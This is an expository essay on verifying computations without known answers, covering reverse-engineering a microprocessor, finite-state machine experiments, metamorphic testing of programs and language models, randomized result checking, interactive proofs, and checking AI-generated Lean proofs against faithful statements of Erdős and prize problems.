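People can know what a machine is doing and still not understand how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. The Visual6502 team had photographed its circuits and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). A simulation based on this map could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of each game as a different behaviour, as if they were studying an animal.

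Researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Only some of the games needed the remaining few hundred. Some transistors mattered for just one game, such as Donkey Kong, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they were specific to it. The game's rules are in the cartridge's memory, and the transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A transistor that only one of these games needed at start-up could be essential to many others.

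The other methods had similar problems. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of them was directly responsible for it. Regions of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. Testing whether activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another revealed some real connections but missed others. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise these because they already knew what 25 of the chip's signals were for.

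A reader who knew computer architecture would expect the processor to repeatedly fetch an instruction from memory, decode it and carry it out. They would look for registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each, and for an arithmetic unit with a row of one-bit adders, each passing a carry to the next. They could do this without knowing which game was running. Jonas and Kording think researchers might be able to search for an adder directly if they understood binary encoding and could control one region's inputs and outputs. They also think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

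Jonas and Kording's study shows that predicting a chip's behavior perfectly is not enough to understand it. Anyone with the simulation can predict the voltage on every wire without knowing what a register is. Michael Dawson's *Algorithms from Artifacts*, on LibreTexts, has a smaller example, much like Rapaport's spreadsheet. Readers of one of Dawson's textbooks can carry out a table of instructions with pencil and paper before they learn that it adds two numbers. The study does not show that a stranger could never understand the chip, because Jonas and Kording describe their use of the methods as naive, and three boot sequences are a narrow sample of what a processor can do.

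### A sealed box with two buttons

Investigators could look inside both the mechanism and the chip. A stranger with a sealed machine can only press its buttons and watch what happens. In *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire prove that if the machine could be anything, no finite number of questions is enough to work out what it computes. As with the calculator tests, another machine could give the same answers to all of those questions and differ on one that nobody asked.

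Edward Moore had shown in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that a limit on the machine's memory changes this. Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each press of a button moves the machine from one state to another, and the output depends only on the state it is in. For example, take a box with buttons marked 0 and 1 and a light that is off to begin with. It is a parity machine, which means that the light is on when someone has pressed 1 an odd number of times:

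| Light now | After pressing 0 | After pressing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | on |
| on | on | off |

A stranger who knows that the box has at most two states can work out how it operates with four presses: 0, 1, 0, 1. The light will be off, on, on and off. Since the light has been both off and on, the box must have one state for each. That leaves 16 ways to fill in the table. Each press settles one of the table's four entries, so only one table remains.

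If the box could have three states, these presses would not be enough. It might be a machine whose light is on only when someone has pressed 1 exactly once. That machine also gives off, on, on, off, but if the stranger presses 1 again, its light stays off, while the parity machine's comes on. It follows from one of Moore's theorems that if two such machines with m and n states ever differ, they differ within

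m + n − 2

presses of being switched on. For two states and three, this is three presses. A stranger who can restart the box can therefore confirm that it is the parity machine by trying all eight sequences of three presses. If the box might have 20 states, there are over a million sequences to try.

Moore also found limits that remain even when the number of states is known. Someone who is given the "exactly once" machine after its owner has pressed 1 twice will never see the light come on, and cannot learn what the machine used to do. For some machines, no single series of presses can reveal the starting state, even to someone who has the full table, because a press that distinguishes one pair of states makes another pair impossible to tell apart. Two machines with the same table may also work differently inside. Dawson explains how timing can help tell them apart. If a calculator takes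 steadily longer over 9 × 1, 9 × 2 and 9 × 3, it may be multiplying by repeated addition.

Dana Angluin's algorithm in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) is much faster than trying every sequence. It uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the observer asks for the output after a particular sequence, which anyone can find out by pressing the buttons. In an equivalence query, the observer asks whether a proposed table is right, and if it isn't, a teacher supplies a sequence on which it fails.

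For the parity machine, the learner asks whether the light is on after no presses, after 0, after 1, after 1 then 0, and after 1 then 1. The answers are off, off, on, on and off. The learner proposes the parity table, and the teacher accepts it. The "exactly once" machine would give the same five answers, but the teacher would reject the table and point out that the light is off after three presses of 1. The learner could then work out that two presses of 1 don't return the box to its starting state, even though the light is off in both cases, and would add a third state. Each rejected table leads the learner to add at least one state, so for a machine that needs n states, the learner proposes at most n − 1 wrong tables. The number of membership queries grows at most polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

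But the teacher has to know the machine already, or have another way to find a mistake in the table. Angluin showed that random tests can replace the teacher if the learner accepts a table that is probably right about most inputs. As with the 300 randomly chosen sums, this guarantee covers only inputs picked the same way as the tests.

### Machines without a code

As with the ten-pulse conductor, a complete description of the box is not enough to determine what it is for. The box could be a device for checking messages for errors, with a 0 button that is meant to do nothing, or a bedside lamp with two buttons, one of which is broken.

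The stranger at least knows what counts as an input and an output, because the box has buttons and a light. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, consider systems where nobody has that information. They call ordinary computers "constructed" because engineers choose a code for reading the machine's physical states before they build it. Brains, insect colonies and cells have no such code, so a scientist who wants to treat one as a computer has to infer a code or impose one.

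Wolpert and Korbel define what would make a code acceptable. Let φ(y) be all the physical states that stand for the abstract state y. Over some period, let f be the change that physics makes to the system and g the change that the abstract machine is supposed to make. The system emulates the abstract machine if

f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y))

for every y and every period. In other words, a system that starts in a state standing for y must always end up in one that stands for the right successor of y. This is stricter than the earlier formula for a correct output, which concerned only the final answer.

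A system can satisfy this definition for many abstract machines at once. For example, a reader can treat a computer that can run any program as a machine that runs only one, by considering only the states in which it is running that program. Wolpert and Korbel therefore look for the whole set of machines that a system emulates. Like Aaronson, they want to stop the reader from doing the computing, so they suggest limiting how much computation the encoding and decoding can take.

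Assuming the system is good at some task can narrow the choice further. Neuroscientists do this when they set an animal a memory test and look for the algorithm its brain uses. The assumption may be wrong, and for most natural systems nobody knows of a suitable task. But the code need not come from the people who built the machine. Wolpert and Korbel imagine humans discovering an alien computer with its instruction manual, which would tell them how to read the computer.

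### What the stranger needs to know

The people who deciphered the Antikythera mechanism did not know its task beforehand. They knew Greek, the arithmetic of gears and the cycles that ancient astronomers used, so they could list what such a device might do. They then used the teeth, dials and inscriptions to rule out most of the possibilities. Jonas and Kording knew which games the chip was running, but their methods made no use of how computers are organised. The stranger with the sealed box needed to know a limit on the number of states. In each case general knowledge mattered more than knowledge of the particular task. Brains are harder because researchers may need to guess the task before they can choose a code.

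An observer must know the intended function to judge an output, as the calculator argument holds, but can sometimes learn that function from the machine. A stranger may even become confident enough to say that part of the machine is wrong. Wright reconstructed the Antikythera mechanism's display of the Moon's phases, which includes one of the surviving gears. Jones notes that the reconstruction works only if someone fitted this gear facing the wrong way. Researchers who accept the reconstruction have begun to treat their theory of the display as a specification, much as Turner described, and the gear's orientation as a mistake. Someone who thought the gear was facing the right way would need a different theory of what the display was meant to show.

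## How can a program be tested when nobody knows the right answers?

Anna could test a calculator on 57+68 because she knew the sum, but many programs are written to find answers that nobody knows. Astronomers, for instance, use programs that model hot, electrically charged gas to interpret telescope data. *Reliability in the Face of Complexity* points out that such a program can run without crashing and still be wrong, and that its programmers usually have no correct answer to compare its output with.

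A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is right, such as a table of known values, a calculation by hand or an expert's opinion. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued that testers often have no oracle, or have one that would take too much work to use. Some programs are written to find answers that nobody has, and others print so many figures that nobody could check them all. She also discussed testers who misunderstand what a program is for and so confidently check it against the wrong specification.

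A tester without an oracle can still find faults. The sine of an angle is always between −1 and 1, so someone who can't calculate a sine still knows that a program is wrong if it gives 3. Similarly, Chloe knew only that the sum had to be odd. A reader of DevelopSense describes testing a program for complicated calculations while waiting for an expert to supply the correct results. The reader found two faults before the expert had finished. A figure went up when it should have gone down, and some totals left out items they should have included.

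Checks like these catch only answers that are badly wrong. The sine of 28 degrees is about 0.4695, but a program that gives 0.48 would still pass a range check. Weyuker warned that experts also accept wrong figures that look plausible. An accountant would question a report that a large company had $3 in assets, but might not notice a total that was one percent too high.

### The experimenter's regress

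Physicists have had to decide whether an instrument worked without knowing whether there was anything for it to detect. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, from the vibrations of a large aluminium bar. He reported about seven signals a day. Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing.

In *My Eureka Moment*, Collins (2010) recalls recognizing a problem with testing gravitational-wave detectors in 1972, between interviews with scientists. He had earlier studied people who were building a new kind of laser, and anyone could tell whether one of these lasers worked because its beam made concrete smoke. There was no equivalent test for a gravitational-wave detector. A working one might detect waves, as Weber claimed, or it might find nothing because the waves were too weak. To learn which, physicists needed a good detector.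 But to know that a detector was good, they needed to know that it gave the right result, which depended on whether there were detectable waves. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. It is related to Roxanne's bootstrapping with her fuel gauge, except that the physicists had several detectors, which gave conflicting results.

Collins concluded that scientific criteria alone could not have ended the dispute. The physicists told him that they judged one another's experiments partly by the experimenter's personality, the size of the laboratory and even nationality. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on Collins's book, Feiten objects that people may use such criteria even when scientific ones exist.

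Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* that Weber's critics had good reason to trust their detectors because they had calibrated them. They sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected the pulses, which neither Weber nor critics using his method of analysis could do. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and found no signal when they analysed their own data by Weber's method. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences between his two detectors.

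Collins replies that physicists could have argued about whether the pulses resembled gravitational waves. According to Feiten, one researcher did object that an electrical pulse acts on one end of a bar while a wave would act on all of it, and he tried calibrating his detector with a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his results for longer if he had rejected the electrical calibration.

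Collins is right that calibration requires prior knowledge, since physicists need a theory of how waves and pulses move a bar. But they can test that theory without knowing whether any waves are reaching the Earth, and this is enough to break the circle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the case is unusual, because in most experiments the calibration signal is clearly a good substitute for the real one. An example in the 2002 version of the encyclopedia's entry is a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light by wavelength. Its users can test it on hydrogen, whose pattern of lines they already know.

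Calibration need not be wholly separate from measurement. Perovic (2017) argues in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* that physicists at that particle accelerator calibrate and measure by closely connected procedures, and that this does not trap them in the experimenter's regress.

Computer simulations raise the same problem. A weather simulation usually replaces smoothly changing quantities with values at points on a grid, so it only approximates the solution to the scientists' equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes two ways to check the approximation. Scientists can run the program on a problem whose exact solution they know, much as they might send a known pulse into a detector. They can also make the grid finer and see whether the results settle on one value.

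Both checks can mislead, because the problems that scientists can solve exactly may be easier than the ones they care about, and results may settle on a wrong value. The *Annotated bibliography* (2023) on the philosophy of astrophysics summarises the philosopher Marie Gueguen's argument that errors in the numerical method can themselves make results converge. Even an exact solution would be wrong about the weather if the equations left out something important, so scientists also have to compare the results with observations. Observations are often scarce where scientists most need a simulation.

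### Relations between answers

A tester who knows none of the right answers may still know how they are related. For example, the sine of an angle is the same as the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle:

sin(x) = sin(180° − x).

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) uses the identity sin(x) = sin(180° − x) to illustrate metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's answers to related inputs are consistent with each other. The tester runs a sine program on 28 degrees and then on 152 degrees. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, and the tester can know this without knowing the correct sine of either angle.

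Wrong programs can satisfy the relation too. A program that gives 0 for every angle passes, and so does one that doubles every sine. *PSALM* (2025) discusses a more demanding relation:

sin(x + y) = sin(x) sin(90° − y) + sin(y) sin(90° − x).

Testing this relation takes five runs of the program, one for each sine in the formula. A program that doubled every sine would fail the test, because the left side would double while the right side quadrupled. But a program that always gives 0 would pass, as would one that always gives 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The tester can rule out both by also checking that the program gives 1 for the sine of 90 degrees.

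A program that multiplies every angle by five before taking its sine satisfies both relations for all angles. It gives the correct answers of 1 for 90 degrees, because 450 degrees is a full turn plus 90, and 0.5 for 30 degrees. But for 45 degrees it gives about −0.71, and a tester who knows that sines are positive between 0 and 180 degrees would see that this is wrong. *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats a relation as a piece of knowledge about a function. Each piece excludes some wrong programs, and testers have to know the function well enough to choose pieces that exclude the likely mistakes.

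Testers also have to choose relations that hold. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that people usually pick relations by hand, which takes a deep understanding of the program and its subject, and that a violation may mean the relation doesn't fit the program. This is a particular problem with language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Many researchers have tried the method on them, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models.

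*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments. It collected 191 relations from earlier work and tried 36 of them on three models, in about 560,000 tests. One relation requires a model to give the same answer when the input is paraphrased. GPT-4 violated it when asked whether one sentence followed from another. It correctly answered that the first sentence left the question open, but after a paraphrase it answered that the second sentence did follow.

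The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average. But when Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms occurred because it is difficult to state exact relations for ordinary language. For instance, replacing a word with a near-synonym can change what a sentence means, so a different answer may be right. The method also found some faults that tests against human-labelled answers had missed.

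Language models can also propose relations for testing other programs. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) describes systems in which a model reads a program's specification, derives relations from it and writes code to test them. This saves work, but somebody still has to supply the specification.

### Two programs that agree

Ben cannot add 57 and 68, but he could borrow a second calculator and type the sum into both. Suppose the earlier figures apply to each calculator independently. Each has a 50% chance of being sound, and a faulty one has a 10% chance of showing the right sum and otherwise shows one of 99 wrong numbers.

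If the first calculator is sound, it shows the right sum. The second agrees with it if it is also sound (probability 0.5) or if it is faulty but happens to be right (probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), so the chance of agreement is 0.55.

If the first calculator is faulty, the two can agree in two ways. The second may be sound and the first may happen to show the right sum, again with probability 0.05. Or both may be faulty and show the same number. Two faulty calculators both show the right sum with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the same wrong number with probability 99 × (0.9/99)², or about 0.008, which makes about 0.018 in total. The second calculator has a 50% chance of being faulty, so this adds about 0.009, and the chance of agreement is about 0.059.

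The likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.059, or about 9.3. If the calculators agree, Ben's probability that the first is sound rises from 0.5 to about 0.90. Anna reached 0.91 by knowing the sum, so Ben can be almost as confident without that knowledge.

This depends on faulty calculators rarely making the same mistake. Suppose two faulty ones agreed half the time, perhaps because cheap designs tend to lose the same carry. If the first calculator was faulty, the chance that the second agreed with it would be 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. Agreement would then be only about 1.8 times as likely with a sound first calculator as with a faulty one, and Ben's confidence that the first was sound would rise to about 0.65. If two faulty ones always agreed, the chance of agreement would be 0.55 whether or not the first was sound, and his confidence would stay at 0.5.

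In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programmers make mistakes independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been tested extensively.

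Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent mistakes would explain. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. People who work separately can still find the same things difficult. Some students, for example, had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can when a computer rounds its numbers.

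Cosmologists have a similar problem when their simulations agree. Simulations predict many more small galaxies around large ones than astronomers have found. In *Validating the Universe in a Box*, Smeenk and Gallagher (2020) point out that the excess could come from a mistake about physics or from how the programs work. Some programs, for instance, weaken gravity at short distances because particles that pass close together would otherwise accelerate unrealistically. Agreement among programs that share such a device cannot show that the result is real. Smeenk and Gallagher recommend isolating possible sources of error and ruling them out rather than relying on agreement.

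### Checking a single answer

Sometimes a tester can check an answer without a second program and without working it out. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to do this for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B, people take each row of A with each column of B, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. With a semicolon between rows, an example is

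A = [1, 2; 3, 4], B = [5, 6; 7, 8], AB = [19, 22; 43, 50].

The 19 comes from 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. Suppose a program gives C = [19, 22; 43, 51] instead, with one wrong entry. The tester tosses a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones, then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two must match. There are four possible lists:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Comparison |
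|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

A claimed product C of two matrices A and B can be checked without knowing the right answer by choosing a random list r of 0s and 1s and comparing Cr with A(Br). If C is wrong, at least half of the possible lists reveal the mistake. The lists can be grouped into pairs that differ only in the position for a wrong entry's column. Changing that position from 0 to 1 changes the difference between Cr and A(Br) in the entry's row by the size of the mistake, so the difference can't be zero for both lists in a pair. After 20 independent rounds, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing.

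Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the usual way takes a billion multiplications. One round of Freivalds's test takes at most three million, so 20 rounds take at most 60 million.

Unlike Ben, the tester doesn't have to assume anything about how faulty programs behave. The probability comes from the coin tosses, so the test works equally well against random, shared and planted errors, as long as nobody can predict the tosses. But passing shows only that this answer is very probably right, and the program might still get the next one wrong.

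Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the approach in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). They defined a program checker as a program that examines another program's output each time someone uses that program, and that may also run it on further inputs. The checker must almost always accept the output if the program is correct on every input, and must almost always report a fault if the output is wrong. If the output is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may do either. They also wanted a checker to do much less work than solving the problem would take, partly so that programmers could not just write the same program again and repeat their mistakes.

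Factoring shows how much less work checking can be. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but he did not find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole announced them in 1903, after what he reportedly called three years of Sundays:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number with computing that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the answer in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors, and anyone who can do long multiplication can check it by hand in an afternoon.

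Some answers are harder to check. If a program finds a route through forty cities that is shorter than 3,000 kilometres, someone can check it by adding up the distances. A report that no such route exists can't be checked this way, because it gives no route to measure.

### Questioning a stronger computer

Interactive proofs can help with answers of this sort. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in the 1980s. A verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover, which may have unlimited power.

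Suppose Ben can't tell red from green, and Anna tells him that two balls which look identical to him are different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours are different, but can only guess if they are the same, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So if she is right in 20 repeated tests, Ben can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference.

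Blum and Kannan's checker for a program that compares networks uses the same idea. Suppose the program reports that networks X and Y have different patterns of connections. The checker picks one of them at random, shuffles the labels on its points and runs the program to compare the result with X. If X and Y had the same pattern, the shuffled network would give no clue to which one it came from, so the program's answer could match the checker's choice only by chance.

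Other interactive proofs use algebra. Take the formula f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Anna claims that its four values add up to 9. Ben could add them himself, but with a hundred variables there would be more than 10³⁰ values, so they use a method that also works for long sums:

1. Anna adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x as a letter, and sends Ben the result, g(x) = 7x + 1.
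2. Ben checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
3. Ben picks a random number for x, such as 5, and works out g(5) = 36.
4. Ben checks that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 10 + 26 = 36.

If Anna had claimed that the total was 10, she would have had to send a false formula, such as 8x + 1, to get past step 2. This formula gives 41 when x is 5, so Ben would have caught her in step 4. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so if Ben chooses from a million numbers, he has at most one chance in a million of missing a false line. With more variables, Anna and Ben deal with them one at a time, and Ben has to work out f only once or twice, at the end.

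Building on this method, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomical time. (Researchers have since used the result as a model for debates between AI systems.)

### The part that people have to supply

Ben could check a sum of 10³⁰ values he could never have added up, but he had to know the formula for f. Someone using Freivalds's test has to know what matrix multiplication is. Both, like someone casting out nines, need to know the intended function but not its value for the input being checked.

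Knowing part of the rule for a correct answer can be enough to find a fault but may not be enough to show that an answer is right. A factoring program could print 1 and the original number, and their product would be correct. To exclude this, the person checking must also require that neither factor is 1. Similarly, someone who checks only that a list of names is in alphabetical order will accept a sorting program's output even if the program has dropped half the names.

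Comparing programs seems to require the least knowledge, but Ben still has to know that both calculators are for adding, because two that multiplied could also show matching results. Knight and Leveson's students all worked from one specification. If it had described the wrong conditions for launching an interceptor, 27 programs that followed it perfectly would have agreed on the wrong decision, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

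## What must people still understand when a computer has checked the proof?

No amount of testing against a specification will reveal a mistake in the specification itself. Mathematicians have had the same problem with proofs. Computers can now check every step of a proof that no person has read, but somebody still has to confirm that its conclusion is what people wanted to prove.

### How a proof checker works

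Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, mathematical statements and proofs. Its whole numbers start from 0, and an operation S gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition:

n + 0 = n
n + S(m) = S(n + m).

A proof that 2+2 is 4 applies these rules until there is nothing left to add:

2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

Harder proofs need many more definitions and the rules of logic, but Lean checks them in much the same way. A person or an AI system can find a proof by any method, including guesswork, but must then supply every step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or a few permitted axioms. The placeholder "sorry" marks a gap in an unfinished proof. As *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) explains,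 a single command lists every axiom a theorem relies on, so a reader can quickly check whether someone has assumed the result.

People who rely on such a check have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about Google DeepMind's collection of mathematical statements in Lean, mentions a kernel flaw that the developers have since fixed. One safeguard is to use several kernels. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) used a second, independent one, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites files showing that six kernels accepted the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can share mistakes, but a false theorem would get past all six kernels only if its proof exploited a mistake they had in common.

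If the kernel is sound, nobody has to read the proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. The proof took 18 pages, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. People still have to read the statement, because the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written and won't catch a mistake in it.

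### One missing hypothesis

Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough to write out in full:

for all whole numbers x, y, z and n, if n > 2, x > 0 and y > 0, then xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ.

Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. If its statement in Lean leaves out the condition "x > 0", the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system asked to prove or disprove this version could disprove it in one line, and the kernel would rightly accept the disproof.

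A faulty definition can instead make a claim too easy to prove. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficients are all odd, including those of powers that don't appear in it. In 3x² + 5x + 1, for example, the coefficient of x³ is 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so anyone could have proved that all polynomials with odd coefficients had whatever property they chose.

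The collection holds 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have corrected 291 mistakes in them. In nearly half of these mistakes, the formal version misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis. In about a third, the person writing the formal version had overlooked how Lean treats some object or operation. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 for 2 − 3.

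The 291 corrections include only the mistakes that people found. An audit of a fixed sample of 100 statements gives a better idea of the error rate. *Formal Conjectures* reports that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could have given a solver undeserved credit. The sample came from known theorems, textbook facts and simple tests, so the rate among open problems may be different.

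A proof can expose a faulty statement. A three-line proof of a conjecture that experts have failed to settle for decades is much more likely if someone has misstated the conjecture. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, and inspecting the results mostly turns up faulty statements.

Reading the statement can also be a large job, because it means reading every definition that the statement depends on. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) comes with about 240,000 lines of Lean. Its main theorems take 16 or 17 results from earlier papers as hypotheses, which the kernel does not check. The project estimates, from an AI model's review of a sample, that 40 to 50 of its definitions and other declarations would take significant work to verify.

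### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 124 can be put in terms of coins. Choose some different whole numbers, all at least 3, and mint one coin for each of their powers. For 3, 4 and 7 the coins are

1, 3, 9, 27, ...
1, 4, 16, 64, ...
1, 7, 49, 343, ...

Suppose we subtract 1 from each chosen number, and the reciprocals of the results add up to at least 1. Here the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can someone with these coins pay every sufficiently large amount exactly?

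They can, and the reason is short. In increasing order, the coins are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. The three 1s pay any amount up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, the 4 to 10, and the 7 to 17. No amount is skipped as long as each new coin is worth at most one more than the total of the earlier coins. If the next coin is worth x, the powers of 3 among the earlier coins add up to at least (x − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3, and the powers of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6. Together they total at least x − 1, so the next coin is never too big.

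In a harder version the smallest coins are missing. Without the 1s, nobody can pay 5 or 6 with the coins for 3, 4 and 7, and the argument can't get started. The question is whether every amount beyond some point can still be paid. (The chosen numbers must then have no common factor, since even coins could never pay an odd amount.)

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, "before everyone goes crazy", someone who knew the Erdős problems first needed to confirm that the formal statement was right. He also wanted to know whether anybody had already solved the problem.

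Buzzard had noticed an apparent problem with DeepMind's formal statement. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement did include an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the mistake did no harm.

Bloom replied to Buzzard within hours, confirming that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem Erdős had posed, but only the easier of two versions. Erdős had posed that version by himself in two fairly obscure collections of problems published in 1997. The harder version was in a 1996 paper he wrote with three colleagues, and Aristotle's proof did not seem to bear on it. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder problem both times and misstated it. He called this speculation, and considered it weak evidence against the idea that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution.

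Terence Tao gave a similar account, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", and without it the problem followed from a known result, Brown's criterion, which is the rule about the size of each new coin. Nobody had noticed this until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the problem.

The important mistake was therefore probably in the English text. A perfect translation into Lean would have preserved it, and no check of the proof could have revealed it. Someone had to know the 1996 paper to find it.

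### Where 68 statements came from

Epoch AI, a research group, published a benchmark called FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026. Bloom chose problems that he considered hard and interesting, and AI systems have to prove or disprove them in Lean. Where a problem was ambiguous, he picked the question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one.

The benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) has 68 formal statements covering 65 problems. Fifty of the statements, covering 48 problems, come from DeepMind's collection. Adamczewski and Bloom used AI to write the other 18, which cover 17 problems because one problem has two parts. One of the 48 problems has three statements. It asks how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points a distance of 1 apart have the same colour. The answer must be 5, 6 or 7, so each possible answer has its own statement.

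Bloom reviewed each of the 18 new statements against the original problem. Epoch AI still warned that errors might remain, since its staff were "not Lean experts", and it looked for more reviewers.

A program called Comparator checks the solutions. It takes a trusted copy of the statement and the solver's file, and accepts the file only if:

- the solver has proved exactly the trusted statement;
- every definition that the statement depends on is unchanged, so that a solver cannot, say, redefine "prime" to make a conjecture about primes trivial;
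- the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three;
- the kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from scratch.

Comparator protects against a solver who cheats. But it compares one formal text with another, so it can't detect when the trusted copy fails to express Erdős's question. Getting the question right depended on Bloom and the people who wrote the statements.

Careful reading becomes harder as AI systems produce more proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. The release made this fairly easy by listing the name, file and axioms of twelve main statements, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. In October OpenAI released over 700 proofs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*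 (2026), that release solved many of the benchmark's 68 problems at once, and 17 had been solved by the end of the month. If three in every hundred of OpenAI's statements were weaker than intended, as in the audit of DeepMind's sample, about 20 of the 700 proofs would show less than they seemed to. The true number could be much lower or higher, since these were different statements from different writers.

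### Which prize problem?

Experts had to work out exactly what AI systems had proved about two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats at regular intervals. Under C and D, a smooth flow can break down in those two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

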